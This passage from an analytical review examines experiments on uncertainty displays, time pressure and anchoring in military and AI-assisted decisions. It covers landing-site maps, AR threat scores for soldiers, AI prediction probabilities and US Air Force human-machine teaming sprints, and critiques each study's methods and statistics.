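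With only about 11 operators in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large change in accuracy. It is also unclear whether fewer attempts were a benefit, because the operators may have understood the data sooner or may have stuck with their first label.

### Six landing sites and 25 seconds

In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, Korporaal, Ruginski and Fabrikant (2020) tested a much simpler mark on a map. Their 34 participants had no relevant training and imagined that they were pilots for Rega, the Swiss air rescue service. On each of 16 maps, they were asked to choose the suitable landing site nearest the casualty from six options. A site was suitable if its slope was 15 degrees or less (ideally 10 or less) and it was at least 100 metres from cables and 200 metres from ski lifts.

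On half of the maps, black dots covered areas where the true slope might differ from the mapped one by more than 5 degrees. Half of the participants had a 25-second countdown. The researchers chose that limit after 11 people in a pilot study took about 35 seconds on average.

Neither the dots nor the countdown significantly affected accuracy, and 89% of choices were correct overall. But the dots changed which correct site people chose, multiplying by 3.9 the odds that they chose a flatter site further from the casualty. If half of the participants would have chosen that site without dots, about 80% would choose it with them. The countdown did not weaken this effect.

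Korporaal and colleagues interpret the shift as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh possible losses more heavily than equal gains. A simpler explanation is that the flatter site was the better choice. A mapped slope of 12 degrees that may be wrong by more than 5 could be 17, which is too steep for landing. An ideal slope of 8 degrees would still be acceptable after an error of that size. The researchers counted both sites as correct, but a pilot who can see the dots has a good reason to fly a little further to the flatter one.

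Participants without a countdown spent about 4 extra seconds on maps with dots, while those with a countdown spent almost no extra time. So people could use the dots even when they were in a hurry. But the rushed group ran out of time on 28 of its 272 decisions, which the accuracy figures exclude. If 89% of the group's other choices were correct, it found a good site in time on only about 80% of the maps. The countdown also did not raise reported stress, so it may have been less stressful than a real emergency.

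A staff could mark the valley the same way, shading the parts that the overhead images covered badly. The shading would show officers where the count is weak, but the 320 would stay on the screen. We can't tell from the landing maps whether officers would then rely less on that figure.

### A threat score above an approaching soldier

The shortest decisions in this section come from *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), an experiment with 36 active-duty US soldiers whose average age was 23. In virtual reality, each soldier watched a figure walk towards them from 50 or 75 metres away and judged from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

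In every trial, a box surrounded the approaching figure, as it might in a future headset. In some blocks of trials, the software also displayed a threat score from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly an enemy), either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The score changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

Gardony and colleagues expected the scores to improve accuracy but found little evidence of an overall effect. The table shows the share of wrong calls when the camouflage was entirely one side's pattern.

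| | Box only | Box and bar | Box and dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near figure, "enemy" calls | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Near figure, "friendly" calls | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| Far figure, "enemy" calls | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| Far figure, "friendly" calls | 38% | 39% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were careful about calling someone an enemy, so those calls were more reliable than their "friendly" calls. For distant figures, the scores removed that difference. About a third or more of "enemy" calls were wrong with a score, compared with fewer than a fifth without one, and "friendly" calls were no more reliable than before. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the machine more when they can't see well, and so are less careful to avoid friendly fire.

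The size of this change is uncertain. The 95% interval for the dots, 20% to 47%, overlaps the interval for the box alone, 6% to 34%. The printed interval for the bar, 1% to 22%, does not contain the reported figure of 39%, so one of them must be a misprint.

Timing may explain part of the harm. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average. By then a figure walking briskly would have covered about six metres, so the soldiers were using the score when it was close to its least accurate. A planning system that displays a first estimate while still processing images would create the same problem, because officers in a hurry would act on the least accurate estimate.

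The experiment could also have measured anchoring, because the score was a number that moved partly at random. The researchers could have compared trials in which it started high with trials in which it started low, but they report no such comparison. They excluded 16 blocks of trials because eye tracking suggested that the soldier was drowsy, although officers in a real headquarters may be drowsy too. This and other exclusions left 29 soldiers.

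Other military researchers have also concentrated on identifying or locating things. In *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, Bisantz, Cao and colleagues had people play a "missile defense" game in which they decided whether to destroy moving objects, and tested transparency and numerical labels as ways of showing uncertainty about each object's identity. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014), three of whose authors worked at US Navy laboratories, describes earlier work in which uncertainty displays helped people locate submarines and identify radar contacts. Locating a submarine is the closest of these tasks to counting vehicles, because an estimated position, like a count, can be wrong by a little or a lot. Researchers could use it to test whether people stay too close to the position a machine suggests first.

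### A probability beside the prediction

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with 445 people recruited online. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the participants were not soldiers. Each participant judged 40 cases from one of three datasets, which covered people's incomes, credit or school performance. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a probability. The AI was right on 76% to 88% of the cases, depending on the dataset.

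The prediction made people much more accurate than working alone. Adding the probability improved accuracy further, by about a quarter as much, and this gain was only just significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the probability were also better at knowing when they were right, and they took no longer to answer. Participants answered 48 cases, including practice, and most finished in under 20 minutes, or less than 25 seconds a case, though they had no deadline.

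In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty either as a single probability or as a range of probabilities, drawn as a needle on a dial or as a dotplot. The format made no significant difference. Dotplots led to better choices than intervals did in the bus experiments, but those tasks needed different information. In a yes-or-no question where both mistakes are equally bad, people need only know which side of 50% the probability is on, and every format shows that. Bus riders had to weigh waiting longer against missing the bus, and a commander with a 17% threshold has to make a similar trade-off.

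The probabilities were also better than an ordinary system could be relied on to produce. Marusich and colleagues ran the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case and took the spread of its answers. They then checked the results against the true answers, which they already had, and wrote that the method would be "reckless and naive" without them. Using the Brier score, averaged over the copies, they found that scores above about 0.25 went with wrong predictions and scores below it with right ones. But that is nearly true by definition, because the squared gap between a probability and the true answer (1 or 0) exceeds 0.25 exactly when the probability is on the wrong side of one half. The check does not establish that predictions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

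Even with these probabilities, people rarely beat the AI. Two of 150 did when they saw only its prediction, and 7 of 148 did when they also saw the probability. They had the same facts as the model, so they had little to add. An officer with information the model lacks, such as a scout's report, might gain more from knowing how uncertain the prediction is.

### Experienced users and crowded screens

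Officers might reasonably worry that uncertainty displays will slow them down. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian defence department, describes earlier experiments in which the displays significantly slowed inexperienced users but not experienced ones. The displays improved decisions on fairly easy tasks but not on hard ones, which is discouraging because a staff needs the most help with hard estimates.

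The evidence on adding words or numbers is mixed. Chung and Wark describe a target identification task in which people did worse with a symbol and a written confidence level than with the symbol alone. In *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025), a small study of command-and-control screens, users had the best awareness of the situation when labels always showed the probability, so that they did not have to move the cursor over an object to find it. Both results are plausible, since a label that repeats a symbol adds clutter, and people may not read a probability they have to look for.

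Chung and Wark also point out that the experiments they reviewed measured things such as response time and confidence, but did not test whether seeing the uncertainty helped people understand operational risk better. They expected experienced users to be hard to recruit for such tests.

### From 19 minutes to less than one

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with serving personnel in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams spend about two weeks building tools beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Crews then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. The results come mainly from the Air Force's public affairs office and the officers who run the programme, so they deserve some caution.

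In an Air Force DASH sprint in April 2025, crews decided which actions, such as attacking or resupplying, were possible for an object on the battlefield. Henley reports that decision-support tools cut average decision time to a seventh and that the machines made about as many errors as people (*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, 2025). Because crews always worked unaided first and then used the tools on a similar scenario, practice may explain some of the time saved, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold reduction.

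*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI tools matched weapons to targets. The tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, about as accurately as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check the options for one problem. Officers will therefore look at whatever the software ranks highest, and the ranking may become the anchor.

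In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and AI tools produced courses of action, meaning complete proposals for reaching the commander's goal. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their proposals were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's proposals were viable.

That comparison is between the best of several tools and people working outside their specialities. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, as saying that the organizers deliberately stressed participants with unfamiliar problems and about 20 pages of reading. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind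 the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and document beforehand so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operations.

The speed also changes how officers work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said the AI "gave us a solid starting point to build from" and judged some of its proposals to be about 80% of a solution. People tend to adjust too little when they build from a starting point. Nguyen's crew may have corrected the remaining 20%, or they may have accepted a plan they would have rejected if they had written their own first. The published results don't show which, because they include speed and validity but not how far the final plans differed from the AI's first proposals.

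In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for all three jobs in one experiment. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour by hand, and that with the tool they finished five or six in that time. This is one officer's account after a week of practice, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data analysis was still under way. A later sprint gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Such problems are closer to a commander's real decisions, but the article gives no figures on speed or accuracy.

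### Seconds, minutes, hours and days

The table puts these decisions on one time scale, with the people who made them and what the researchers or the Air Force reported.

| Decision | Time | Who decided | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or enemy at 50 to 75 metres | about 3 seconds | active-duty soldiers | right and wrong calls |
| Weapon for a target | under 10 seconds | AI tools | speed, number of options, accuracy |
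| Helicopter landing site | up to 25 seconds | members of the public | choice, speed, confidence |
| Course of action | under 1 minute | AI tools | speed, viability |
| Identity of an aircraft | a few minutes | air traffic operators | labels, attempts, accuracy, workload |
| One tasking with AI | 10 to 12 minutes | battle managers | number completed |
| Course of action by hand | about 19 minutes | battle managers | speed, viability |
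| One tasking by hand | 50 to 60 minutes | battle managers | number completed |

Engagements, such as shooting at a soldier or an aircraft, take seconds or a few minutes. Battle management tasks take minutes to an hour, but each usually produces only part of a plan. Developing courses of action, for example, is one of 13 steps the Air Force counts towards an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, a crew would need about four hours, although the steps surely differ in length. Planning a campaign takes a staff days or weeks, and none of these experiments covered it.

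The vehicle count in the valley could be needed under almost any degree of time pressure. A crew redirecting aircraft might need it in two minutes, while a staff planning next week's advance could spend a day on it. Both would see the same number on the screen, but only the planning staff would have time to find out where it came from.

None of the experiments in the table measured anchoring on a number. The best evidence of anchoring under time pressure still comes from pathologists, who gave a machine's percentage more weight during a 10-second countdown. Serving soldiers and battle managers have worked with AI in several experiments, but none of these tested whether any of the four remedies reduces anchoring in officers' numerical estimates.

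A future sprint could measure how strongly a machine estimate anchors officers' judgements. All the officers would get the same reports on the valley, half would see a machine estimate of 240 vehicles and half one of 400, and each would write down a figure. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of 60 vehicles and the anchoring index were 0.49, as Jacowitz and Kahneman found, the groups' averages would differ by about 78 vehicles. Ten officers per group would usually be enough to detect that difference.

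Testing a remedy is much harder. To show that displaying an interval, or having officers make their own estimate first, halved the pull of the machine's number, the organizers would need about 300 officers in four equal groups if each officer estimated one quantity. Asking each officer to estimate ten quantities would reduce that number considerably, and the crews already spend two weeks at the experiment.
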